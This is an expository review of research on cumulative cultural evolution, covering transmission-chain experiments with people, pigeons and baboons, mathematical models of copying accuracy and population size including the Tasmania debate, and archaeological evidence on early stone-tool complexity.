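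Defenders of technical reasoning have a good reply. Every generation brought roughly the same modest intuitions to the task, so the flat scores show that the wheel could improve without people understanding it better, but not that it would have improved if nobody had understood anything about it. The test may also have missed practical understanding that people can use but not apply to pictures of wheels.

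*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes how researchers on both sides of the debate have used versions of the wheel experiment to support their case. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another experiment in the same framework found that understanding the technology did help improve it. The two findings are compatible, because understanding can speed up improvement that would continue more slowly without it.

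The wheel also limited how much understanding could help, because participants could move its four weights but couldn't redesign the axle or replace the wheel. Derex and colleagues consider the wheel a conservative test because it has only two relevant properties, while a real bow has many more and is harder to understand. That is reasonable for fine-tuning a bow, but we can learn little from the test about how somebody came to make the first one.

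To test whether understanding is necessary, experimenters would also have to remove participants' physical intuitions. They could show the same 20,736 arrangements on a screen, disguising the positions so that nobody could tell they belonged to a wheel. If these chains improved just as fast, physical intuition would have contributed little.

### Pigeons that split the difference

Studying other animals is another way to exclude abilities that people bring to every experiment. *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups* (Sasaki and Biro, 2017) reports the pigeon chains that Mesoudi and Thornton accepted as cumulative culture. Each chain had five generations, and each generation made 12 flights home from a site 8.6 kilometres away. The first generation was a lone bird, and each later generation paired an experienced bird with a newcomer.

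By the fifth generation, the routes were 1.2 kilometres shorter than in the first. Birds that made all 60 flights alone shortened theirs by only 0.05 kilometres over the same period, and pairs that stayed together lengthened theirs by 0.04 kilometres. Sasaki and Biro proposed that pigeons pool what they know, learn the resulting route and drop changes that make it worse.

Later work suggests that pigeons may not need to judge routes. In *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026) used a computer to combine the routes of the lone birds into artificial chains. They tried seven rules, ranging from averaging two routes to favouring the better one. Every rule made routes shorter over the generations, but only simple averaging also reproduced the roughly equal influence that experienced birds and newcomers had on each other.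 Banerjee and colleagues conclude that shorter routes are not sufficient evidence of cultural transmission.

Averaging works because different birds stray to different sides of the direct line, so their errors partly cancel. A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that each bird's own route has an independent error with variance σ², and that every pair flies halfway between its members' routes. If the experienced bird's route has an error variance of *v*, the variance for the pair is

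(*v* + σ²) / 4

The variance starts at σ² and falls to 0.5σ² in the second generation, then to 0.375σ², 0.344σ² and 0.336σ² in the next three. It approaches a third of σ² and can't go lower, because each newcomer adds new error. With averaging alone, the birds' routes would therefore improve quickly and then level off, even if they were still far from the best route. Five generations are too few to tell whether real pigeons' routes level off.

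Averaging also does not easily explain the fixed pairs' results. If two birds averaged their routes, they should do clearly better than one, yet the fixed pairs finished only about 0.12 kilometres ahead of the lone birds. Dalmaijer (2024) offers a possible reason in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*. The paper's simulated birds head roughly for home, stay near their partner, remember landmarks and avoid sharp turns, but they never evaluate a route.

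In Dalmaijer's pigeon simulation, a newcomer has no remembered route, so it is more likely than its experienced partner to drift towards home. It pulls the pair slightly off the old detour, then memorises the shorter path. Two birds that have flown together from the start both follow their memories, so neither corrects the other. Routes stopped improving over the generations when Dalmaijer removed the birds' sense of direction, memory or attraction to a partner. The model does not capture everything real pigeons do, but it shows that this kind of improvement may require little cognition.

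The pigeons still meet Mesoudi and Thornton's four core criteria if flying beside another bird counts as social learning, since the criteria don't require an animal to recognise an improvement. Dalmaijer doubts that the simulated birds qualify, because they only follow one another and develop no new behaviour. Either way, the pigeons' success makes the chimpanzees' failures less surprising, because averaging can straighten a route but usually can't combine two methods of opening a box into one that works.

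### Baboons rewarded for not copying

Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, passed patterns along chains of baboons. Each baboon saw some squares light up on a touchscreen and had to touch the same ones. The squares it touched, including any mistakes, became the next baboon's pattern. The baboons reproduced only 37 per cent of the patterns without error in the first generation, but 72 per cent by the twelfth. Accurate copying was therefore partly a result of accumulation, because the patterns changed over the generations into ones the baboons could copy more easily.

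Saldana, Fagot and colleagues then reversed the task in *High-fidelity copying is not necessarily the key to cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Four squares in a grid of 16 lit up, and the participant had to touch four of the *other* squares. Choosing at random would succeed 27 per cent of the time. Twelve baboons formed nine chains of ten generations, each baboon appearing at most once per chain, and 90 children aged five to seven formed nine more.

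Success increased over the generations in both baboons and children. The same baboons improved significantly less on patterns that the computer generated at random. In the chains, the baboons increasingly answered on the opposite side of the screen from the lit squares. If one baboon touches four squares near the top, the next can safely touch four near the bottom, which leaves the top free for the one after. Children also tended to copy the shape they had seen and move it elsewhere, though the task didn't reward this.

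Saldana and colleagues argue that this meets the core criteria for cumulative culture without copying. Baboons also did better with patterns from a single chain than with a mixture from several, so each chain had developed its own system. But the improvement was mainly in the patterns one baboon left for the next, which became easier to deal with, whereas a tool often becomes harder to make as it improves.

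The baboons also had help that no wild animal gets. A computer recorded each response and displayed it exactly to the next animal, so no information was lost between them. The results show that behaviour can become more organised over generations without copying, but not that a community could keep a difficult technique going on its own.

### Simple products and long procedures

The least demanding standard for cumulative culture is improvement over generations, which corresponds to the core criteria. A stricter standard requires a chain of learners to achieve more than one individual given the same number of attempts. An even stricter one requires the chain to produce something that no individual could ever invent. The extended criteria, such as branching into separate lines of development, differ from all three standards.

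| Task | Improved over generations | Did better than individuals with as many attempts | Extended criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rice baskets | Yes | No | None shown |
| Paper containers | Yes | No | None; designs converged |
| Pipe-cleaner carriers | Yes | No | Possibly diversification |
| Stone flakes | No | Not tested | None shown |
| Weighted wheel | Yes | Not tested | None shown |
| Pigeon routes | Yes | Yes | None shown |
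| Touchscreen patterns | Yes | Not tested | None shown |

The evidence for diversification is weak. Lucas and colleagues found that pipe-cleaner carriers from different chains were no more alike in the last generation than in the first. Because the chains started separately, this finding shows that designs can stay different, but not that one design branched into several.

In these tasks, only the pigeons' routes are known to have improved beyond what individuals achieved with equal practice. A lone pigeon settles into a habitual route after about a dozen flights, while people working alone kept improving their baskets and carriers. Replacing experienced members may therefore help most in species that, like chimpanzees, are slow to abandon a method that works.

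People can improve a skill over generations without imitation or teaching when the task is short and they can tell from the product how to make it, as with paper planes and simple containers. Teaching becomes useful when they can't tell this from the product, and for stone flaking even watching an expert was not enough. This pattern supports a conditional version of the claim that cumulative culture needs high-fidelity transmission, in which the need grows as the procedure gets longer and harder to infer.

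People who weren't taught about baskets had still learned elsewhere to tie knots and use a stapler, so even the easy tasks don't show what a mind without human culture could do.

None of these experiments has shown a long, opaque procedure improving from one generation to the next, even when participants could use language freely. Teaching slowed the loss of stone-flaking skill, and presumably a skill must survive before anyone can improve it. To find out whether teaching is also enough for improvement, experimenters would need chains whose members have weeks to master such a procedure before passing it on.

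## Mathematical models of copying accuracy and population size

Experiments with chains of learners rarely run beyond ten or twelve generations, so they can't show what small copying errors do to a skill over centuries. Mathematical models can show this if their assumptions hold. In several models, a slight change in one quantity determines whether skills build up or disappear.

### How accuracy adds up

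Suppose a skill passes down a single line of learners, each of whom copies it correctly with probability *f*, and one error destroys it. Counting the inventor's generation, the skill lasts an average of 1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1/(1 − *f*) generations. Raising the accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore increases this average from 10 generations to 100.

Long procedures are much harder to copy without error. If a skill has ten steps and a learner has to get every one right, the chance of a perfect copy is *f*¹⁰, where *f* is the chance of copying each step correctly.

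| Accuracy per step | One-step skill lasts (generations) | Chance of copying all ten steps | Ten-step skill lasts (generations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 10.5 |

A species that copied 90 per cent of steps correctly would usually lose a ten-step skill at the first attempt to pass it on, while one that copied 99 per cent correctly would keep it for about ten generations. An experiment that tested single steps would find only a modest difference between the two species.

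A skill is more likely to persist if each expert has several learners. If an average of two youngsters try to learn from each skilled animal, the number of skilled animals changes by a factor of 2*f*¹⁰ per generation. When accuracy (*f*) is 0.90, this factor is 0.7 and the skill dies out, whereas at 0.99 it is 1.8 and the skill spreads. The skill needs an accuracy of at least about 0.933 to persist, so a difference as small as that between 0.92 and 0.95 can determine whether a species keeps it.

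These calculations assume that a learner can't repair a mistake. Chimpanzees seem to have cracked nuts in the same way for 4,300 years, which is well over a hundred generations. A single line of learners would need an accuracy above 99 per cent to preserve the technique that long, which seems unlikely given how loosely chimpanzees copy in experiments. A youngster that gets the blow wrong probably keeps trying until the nut opens. Accurate copying matters most for steps that a learner can't check in this way. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that copying by trial and error may even be more robust than precise imitation, which is fully reliable only in a world that stays the same.

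### A simulation of gains and losses

To compare the effects of copying and inventiveness, Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's whole stock of traits. Each group began with two of the ten basic traits that could be invented from nothing. At every step, the group either invented another basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The probability of a loss ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. New versions could be better or worse than the old ones, and groups tended to lose their less useful traits first.

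Lewis and Laland ran the simulation for 5,000 steps, ten times for each combination of probabilities. They merged measures such as the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits into one score for how cumulative each culture was. The loss rate alone explained 75 per cent of the variation in this score. The rate of combination explained 30 per cent and the rate of modification about 10 per cent, while the rate of new invention had no significant effect. These figures overlap because raising one probability means lowering others. Culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or less, and the score rose sharply as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

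The small effect of new invention counts against the idea that apes lack technology because they lack ideas. Chimpanzees given the four-shelf box invented many methods that their companions never adopted.

The threshold of 0.5 is less informative, because it follows almost directly from how the model counts events. Each step adds or removes one trait, so with a loss rate of *r* the stock grows by about 1 − 2*r* traits per step. At a loss rate of 0.6 the stock repeatedly falls to zero, while at 0.4 it gains about 1,000 traits in 5,000 steps. Lewis and Laland partly addressed this problem with a second set of simulations, in which the four rates varied independently, and loss was still the most important. But the threshold is a proportion of events, so it does not mean that animals have to copy correctly half the time.

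Lewis and Laland assumed they could use the loss rate as a stand-in for poor copying because earlier models by Magnus Enquist and colleagues had found that traits last much longer as accuracy rises. But a group can lose a trait for other reasons, such as when the only two members who knew it die. The simulation also can't show whether apes fall above or below the threshold, because when Lewis and Laland wrote, nobody had measured typical copying accuracy for different species or different kinds of social learning.

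### Henrich's model of skill and numbers

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, made population size part of the explanation for cumulative culture. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled member of their group. Most end up less skilled than that person because they can't infer everything from watching, but occasionally someone does better through luck or experiment, and the next generation then has a more skilled person to copy.

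Two quantities describe the copying. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results spread. Henrich assumed that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of *N* results lies about β ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in the group's average skill follows in three steps:

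1. The best member is β ln *N* above the group's average. If everyone copied that member perfectly, the average would rise by this amount.
2. Copying is imperfect, and the average learner falls short of the best member by α − 0.577β.
3. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. It is zero when the number of learners is

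*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A high ratio of α to β means that a skill is hard to copy and that learners mostly fall short in similar ways.

| α/β | Chance that a given learner surpasses the expert | Critical number of learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 55 | 31 |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 230 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,670 |

The last column follows from the middle one. When only one learner in 3,000 surpasses the expert, the skill of a group of 200 will nearly always decline. Increasing the ratio from 6 to 8 multiplies the critical number by more than seven, so a group of 1,000 would improve at the easier skill but lose the harder one.

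Variation among learners helps in Henrich's model because it produces the improvements, whereas every departure from the original was a loss in the simple calculation with *f*. Accurate copying is therefore valuable in his model mainly because it reduces the typical shortfall, and a group that copied perfectly (with α and β both zero) would never improve. This is compatible with Zwirner and Thornton's finding that baskets improved even when people copied them loosely.

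Henrich got a similar threshold with another distribution, so the shape of the curve matters little to the general result. The result does require the assumption that learners can recognise and copy someone unusually skilled, because otherwise a large group's best member has no more influence than anyone else.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, and eventually none. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's archaeological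 record, although some stone tools became finer.

Henrich argued that isolation reduced the number of people who could learn from one another, so that simple skills survived or improved while harder ones decayed. He started from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants and allowed for children, older people and a division of labour between the sexes, which left about 800 potential learners for a given craft. By his formula, 800 learners can maintain skills with a ratio of α to β of up to about 7.3. Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so his explanation does not require differences in intelligence.

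Henrich rejected the alternative explanation that people gave up tools they no longer needed in a cold, maritime climate. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but harsher environment, but had nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger populations to the north. However, Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any of these skills, so he could not independently test whether the lost skills were the ones his model predicts would be lost.

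Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the skills Tasmanians lost were not the difficult ones. Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which is harder. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled as they swam. The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is also doubtful, since Henrich himself mentions a suggestion that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

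Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. Simulations in which learners copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, produced no link between population size and skill. When learners copied someone at random, the link appeared only for some population sizes.

Their third objection concerns other societies. They found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation for differences in technology. Two supported an effect of population size and six did not. Four of those six found that technology varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run short.

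*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the 2004 model had already allowed for learning from parents. If a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, the change in average skill is *p* times as large, but the critical population size stays the same. Later models with different assumptions also linked larger or better-connected populations to more complex culture. In one of them, larger groups kept more separate traits even when children learned only from their parents, because a small group can easily lose a trait by chance.

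The formula with *p* assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, since skill never changes when *p* is zero. If they lost as much as other learners, a group might need up to 1/*p* times as many people to maintain a skill. With one learner in ten copying the best, the critical number of 230 could rise to as much as 2,300. Population size would still have an effect, but the exact thresholds are less trustworthy.

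Henrich and colleagues also object that the negative studies used census counts, whereas the theory concerns how many people share information. A small band that trades with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. This is a fair reading of the original model, which defined *N* this way. It also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers who don't measure contact between groups can attribute any contrary result to unrecorded contact.

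Experiments give the theory better support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that culture was more likely to accumulate in larger or partly connected groups, as the models predict. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depended on this case. They are right about the theory, but they do not answer the objection in their letter that Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, so Tasmania is currently a weak example of the effect sometimes named after it.

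### Small communities and few models

These ideas suggest an explanation for apes based on how they live. Henrich and Tennie report in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* that chimpanzee communities average 46 members and bonobo communities 23. A young chimpanzee can learn from only some of them. At six months, an infant learning about nut cracking has only its mother as a model, and at three and a half years it has access to others only about 10 per cent of the time. It begins to mix more widely after weaning, at four or five, but the sensitive period for skills such as nut cracking seems to start closing soon afterwards. Human children have many more years to find good teachers.

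*The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average and often live with people who are not relatives. Neighbouring chimpanzee communities are usually hostile to each other. Females move between them and may carry skills with them, as the genetic study of tool sets suggests. But newcomers have low rank, which may limit what they and the residents learn from each other.

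Some evidence suggests that population size and social contact matter among apes too. Chimpanzee communities with more females have larger repertoires of behaviour, as do orangutan populations whose members spend more time together. Henrich and Tennie acknowledge that these analyses are limited, and a correlation can't establish whether having more companions leads to more skills or rich habitats support both.

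Henrich's formula gives a reason to doubt that small population size is the main obstacle to cumulative culture in chimpanzees. If all 46 members of an average chimpanzee community could learn from one another, they could maintain skills with an α/β ratio of up to 4.4. To maintain a skill with a ratio of 8, the community would have to grow 36-fold, but 31 learners would be enough if better copying lowered the ratio for that skill to 4. Better copying can make up for a very large shortage of learners because population size enters the formula only through its logarithm. Females also move between communities, so the real pool of learners is larger than 46, which further weakens the population-size explanation.

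*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that social hierarchy, more than any cognitive limit, is the main reason chimpanzees rely on inaccurate forms of learning. A low-ranking animal can't sit close to a dominant one long enough to study a difficult technique, and may not dare to use what it has learned while dominant animals are near. As evidence that chimpanzees can imitate when they get the chance, the article cites juveniles that treat stones as dolls, apparently copying how mothers care for infants.

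Hierarchy probably deprives apes of many chances to learn, but holding a stone like a baby is much less demanding than reproducing a ten-step technique. Bonobos are also a difficulty for the argument. They use tools less than chimpanzees despite being more tolerant and friendlier to neighbouring groups, although they too have hierarchies and their communities are smaller. And some apes fail to learn despite ample access, as Renate did with the peanut box at Chimfunshi.

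Henrich and Tennie put more weight on accuracy. They describe a study in which two-year-old children and all four kinds of ape watched members of their own species work devices that had two solutions. On the first trial, only the children showed any sign of copying the method they had seen. The apes showed signs of copying only when the researchers combined all their trials, and then only in one of two sets of tasks. Henrich and Tennie think that how often and how accurately apes imitate matters more than whether they can imitate at all, because "a little imitation is the same as no imitation in many situations."

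This claim is about how much information gets across, and the models don't specify a mechanism. Better imitation would lower α, and so might teaching, a better memory for long procedures, or a clearer understanding of why each step works. Even if the models are right that accuracy is what apes lack most, they can't show which cognitive explanation is correct.

### Why accurate copying may be hard to evolve

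In 1996, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson offered a reason why natural selection has not given accurate copying to more species, despite its usefulness. Henrich and Tennie call it the start-up problem. The first ape able to learn a ten-step procedure by watching would live in a community where nobody knew one. It could work out by itself what the others did know, so the new ability would bring little benefit, while the larger brain that supports it would still use energy. Natural selection would favor the ability if complex skills were common, but they can't become common until many animals have the ability.

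Henrich and Tennie explain why a small amount of culture may not be enough to start cumulative cultural evolution. A youngster that spends time around nut-crackers has nuts and stones within reach, and it benefits from being better at experimenting with them. Selection may therefore improve individual learning, which also makes simple social learning more productive, and never favour better copying, which takes more resources. A species could stay in this state indefinitely, with clever individuals but technology that hardly changes.

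In the computer model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and social learning evolved under many conditions once transmission accuracy exceeded about 85 per cent, provided social learning was already widespread in the simulated population. When most individuals began by learning alone, which is more plausible for early human ancestors, the required accuracy was close to 100 per cent. According to the article, these figures may be too high because the model was deliberately biased against social learning.

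Montrey and Shultz similarly suggest that stricter or rarer conditions for accurate learning could explain why many animals learn socially but few accumulate culture. Apes may therefore lack an ability that would be useful to them, and its absence is not evidence that the ability requires a large cognitive advance.

The argument depends on accurate copying being biologically demanding and having no other use at first. If Cecilia Heyes is right that children build the ability to imitate out of ordinary associative learning, many of the necessary mechanisms already existed and the barrier was lower. It would also be lower if copying helped early humans in some other way, such as getting along with others, before there was complex technology to learn.

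Henrich has proposed a way past the barrier that needs no initial improvement in copying. As Henrich and Tennie summarise it, more predators on the African savanna forced our ancestors into bigger groups, while an unstable climate made learning from others more worthwhile. Bigger groups would have kept more skills even with ape-like copying, and with more to learn, individuals who copied slightly better would have had an advantage. Longer childhoods, with fathers, aunts and grandmothers helping to raise the young, would have given learners more time and more people to learn from. These social changes would have made the benefits of better copying outweigh its drawbacks.

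## The archaeological record and the open-endedness of human culture

If better copying or bigger groups changed the course of human technology, ancient tools may help date the change. Archaeologists can then ask whether it coincided with larger brains, a new species or a new way of life. Wood and skin tend to rot, so most of the evidence is stone, including some left by chimpanzees.

### Chimpanzee tools that stayed the same

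*4,300-Year-old chimpanzee sites and the origins of percussive stone technology* (Mercader, Barton and colleagues, 2007) describes stones that chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire used about 4,300 years ago, before people founded farming villages in that part of the forest. Some still held traces of starch. *Impacted Bones* estimates that this was about 200 chimpanzee generations ago.

Tennie and colleagues argue that if the method had been copied, copying errors should have changed it by now, unless the design was already hard to improve. Their example of such a design is the lissoir, a bone tool that Neanderthals made and people still use in much the same form. Its stability is not evidence that people can't copy. But they see no reason to think such cases are common, so they conclude that an unchanging method still fits best with an absence of copying.

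Stone remains can reveal only some changes in how chimpanzees crack nuts. In *Revisiting Panda 100, the first archaeological chimpanzee nut-cracking site*, Proffitt, Haslam and colleagues (2018) re-examined 479 pieces of stone from a spot where chimpanzees cracked nuts until 1996. More than three-quarters were under two centimetres long, and whole hammers seldom survive at such sites. Archaeologists can tell from this debris that a chimpanzee pounded something hard, but not how it gripped the hammer or positioned the nut. Copying errors would be most likely to accumulate in those details without spoiling the result. Chimpanzees do vary in such details. Luncz, Wittig and Boesch found that neighbouring communities in the Taï Forest maintain different hammer preferences over time, even though females often move between them.

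The old stones are therefore weak evidence about copying, but they are better evidence about accumulation, because the chimpanzees made no improvement in 4,300 years that was large enough to leave a trace in stone.

### Flakes that people can reinvent

Julio Mercader said in Science News' *Chimpanzee Stone Age* that he would trace simple pounding to a common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, around 6 million years ago. Flaking could have developed from it by accident, when a hammer missed its target and knocked a sharp piece off the anvil. Proffitt and colleagues describe wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil that strike quartz cobbles together and produce sharp flakes, which they ignore. Early human relatives struck flakes on purpose, accurately enough to take several from one stone.

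The earliest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, and Oldowan flaking appears by about 2.9 million years ago, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for time gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa. They found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the knowledge and had to reinvent it.

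One would expect an unbroken record if each generation learned from the last, but also if anyone who needed a sharp edge could work out how to make one. In an experiment published in 2022, William Snyder and colleagues gave people who had never learned to flake stone a problem that required a cutting tool. The participants received suitable stones but no demonstration, and they reinvented early flaking techniques by themselves.

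Snyder's experiment is the human equivalent of a baseline test with naive apes, and it undermines the assumption that the first stone tools are proof of copying. Teaching improved flaking in laboratory studies, but that doesn't show that the technique never arises without teaching. Tennie and colleagues, Snyder among them, argue that the demands of early toolmaking can't prove that toolmakers copied know-how either. But Snyder's participants had modern brains and had used knives all their lives, so they knew a sharp edge was useful. The makers of the Lomekwi tools had neither advantage and may have needed help that a modern adult does not.

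### Counting the steps in a stone tool

If people can reinvent the simplest tools, archaeologists looking for evidence of cumulative culture need to find tools too complex to reinvent. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured complexity by counting procedural units, the distinct techniques used to make a tool. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that they analysed 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

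The researchers also needed to know how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture. For this baseline they used other primates' tools, what inexperienced people produced when they tried to flake stone, and experiments in which stones were struck at random. The figures below come from ScienceAlert and ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

| Tools | Procedural units |
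| --- | --- |
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Only tools made after about 600,000 years ago were significantly more complex than the baseline. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest. That may have been before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated, in which case both inherited cumulative culture.

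The top figure of 18 does not mean that anyone was making 18-step tools 600,000 years ago. The last period spans hundreds of thousands of years, and the sample includes tools from Greenland and the Americas, which only modern humans reached.

The number of techniques used to make a tool also does not measure how difficult the tool is to make. In *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, Paige and Perreault record only whether each of 33 possible techniques is present, not how often the toolmaker repeats it, so a handaxe that takes many careful blows of one kind would score low. In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) point out that a longer procedure can even be easier than a shorter one. In prepared-core flaking, the toolmaker first shapes a stone so that a single blow will detach a flake of roughly predictable form. The toolmaker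 can correct mistakes by reshaping the stone, while a handaxe maker has less room for error.

The date of 600,000 years is also a minimum, because a tool within the baseline could still have been copied. But other finds point to roughly the same period. ASU News mentions hearths, wooden structures and stone blades fixed to handles. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because fixing a stone to a shaft with adhesive is hard to learn by observation alone.

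### What each invention required of a teacher

Even a reliable date would not show how people passed these skills on. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, tried to infer this for 103 cultural traits, from stone hammers to eyed needles, burials and fish hooks. They listed 19 ways in which a trait might pass from an expert to a learner and scored each from 0 to 4. They gave the top score to the simplest way that would be enough to pass on the whole trait, judging this separately for how closely the expert was involved and for how the lessons were organised. They based the scores on archaeology, studies of living societies and modern attempts to reproduce the techniques. After consulting one to three specialists on each trait, they changed about 12 per cent of the scores.

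They estimate that people could learn the earliest traits just by watching an expert at close range. From about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, most new traits needed an expert who deliberately made the actions easier to follow, for instance by slowing down. From about 300,000 years ago, new traits mainly required explanation alongside the action. After about 75,000 years ago, learners typically had to master separate modules that they could also use for other purposes.

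These are informed judgements about what learners would need. The experiments with baskets and pipe-cleaners suggest that such judgements are hard to make, because people often manage with less help than expected. Scorers who regard a trait as complicated will also tend to assign it a more elaborate form of teaching, so complexity and teaching are bound to rise together to some extent.

Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change at any point, and they consider this incompatible with the idea that a single biological change produced modern human cognition. That conclusion goes too far, because a new ability could appear quickly and still take hundreds of thousands of years to show its full effects while people invent the things that depend on it. In the same list, harpoons date from 18,000 years ago and number symbols from 6,000, and presumably neither required a new change in the brain.

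### Large brains and slow technology

Brains grew long before technology began to change quickly. Emory University (2021) reports that brain size nearly tripled over the Lower Palaeolithic, the first part of the Stone Age. Yet only 18 of Colagè and d'Errico's 103 traits appeared in the 2.7 million years before 600,000 years ago, less than one per 100,000 years. Another 33 appeared in the next 500,000 years and 52 in the last 100,000.

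Some of this increase must reflect lost evidence and the choice of traits. Colagè and d'Errico found no significant link between a trait's age and how well it preserves, but their test covers only traits that archaeologists have found, so it can't measure how many early ones disappeared altogether.

Sterelny and Hiscock argue that the gap exists because technology gradually came to depend less on the abilities of individuals. Their main example is the African Middle Stone Age, from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago, which many researchers have taken as the mark of the modern mind. Its basic techniques, including prepared cores and hafting (fixing a stone tool to a handle), appear earlier, but rarely. Sterelny and Hiscock suggest that earlier people could make such tools but found that they took too much effort. When only a few experts in a community make something, there are none to spare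 for children to play with, and a few unlucky deaths can end the tradition. Once many adults have the skill, it takes less effort to learn.

The later record fits this account in one respect, which is that innovations often lasted for thousands of years in one region and then vanished. At one southern African site, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heat-treated their stone between about 90,000 and 80,000 years ago. Their toolkit then came to resemble that of their neighbours. Even if a new mental ability had produced these techniques, the loss of that ability is unlikely to explain why they disappeared.

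Sterelny and Hiscock also doubt that imitation was the crucial ability. Tracking an animal and managing a fire are complex skills that people built up over generations, but neither consists of a fixed set of movements. Stones vary too much for a toolmaker to succeed by repeating someone else's blows, so a learner has to grasp intermediate goals, such as preparing a surface to strike. This is a good argument against equating faithful transmission with copying movements, but it doesn't rule out know-how copying in the wider sense, which includes the order of the steps.

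A simple calculation shows how technology could speed up without any change in the brain. Suppose that each pair of techniques in a community has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of suggesting a useful new one, and each technique has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost. With *n* techniques there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected gain per generation exceeds the expected loss when

0.001 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 > 0.01 × *n*

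which means that *n* must be above 21. Below that number, the community tends to fall back on what individuals can reinvent. Above it, growth feeds on itself. If the chance of loss is halved, the critical number drops to 11, and a community with 15 techniques goes from decline to growth.

Better memory or teaching could halve the losses, but so could a larger population or longer childhoods, so we can't identify the cause of the take-off from its date. Sterelny and Hiscock reach a similar conclusion about the Middle Stone Age, saying that social and environmental causes are sufficient but that changes in the brain remain possible. They are less cautious when they deny that any cognitive threshold separates species that can accumulate culture from those that can't. Their evidence comes mostly from people whose brains were already large, so it has little bearing on whether an earlier ancestor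 had to cross such a threshold first. They themselves think it almost certain that people living 800,000 years ago had skills beyond the reach of the earliest members of our genus.

### Seven alternatives to accumulation

Morgan and Feldman compared human culture with animal culture, epigenetic inheritance (in which parents pass on changes in how genes work without changes to the DNA sequence) and parental effects (in which a parent's condition or behaviour influences its offspring). They concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to human culture, so the start of accumulation may be the wrong thing to look for in the archaeological record.

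ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* gives some of Morgan's examples. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. A young leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. The whales are the better example, because the fungus has changed through its own genetic evolution, which is hard to call an accumulation of anything the ants have learned.

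Morgan and Feldman then considered seven other features that might set human culture apart. In everyday terms, they amount to the following.

| Feature | What might make human culture special |
| --- | --- |
| Inheritance of acquired characters | People pass on what they have learned during their lives |
| Pathways of inheritance | People learn from many others besides their parents |
| Non-random variation | People change things with a purpose in mind |
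| Scope of heritable variation | People can pass on an unlimited range of things |
| Effects on organismal fitness | Culture helps individuals survive and thrive |
| Effects on genetic fitness | Culture affects how many copies of their genes people leave |
| Effects on evolutionary dynamics | Culture alters the course of evolution, as dairy farming did |

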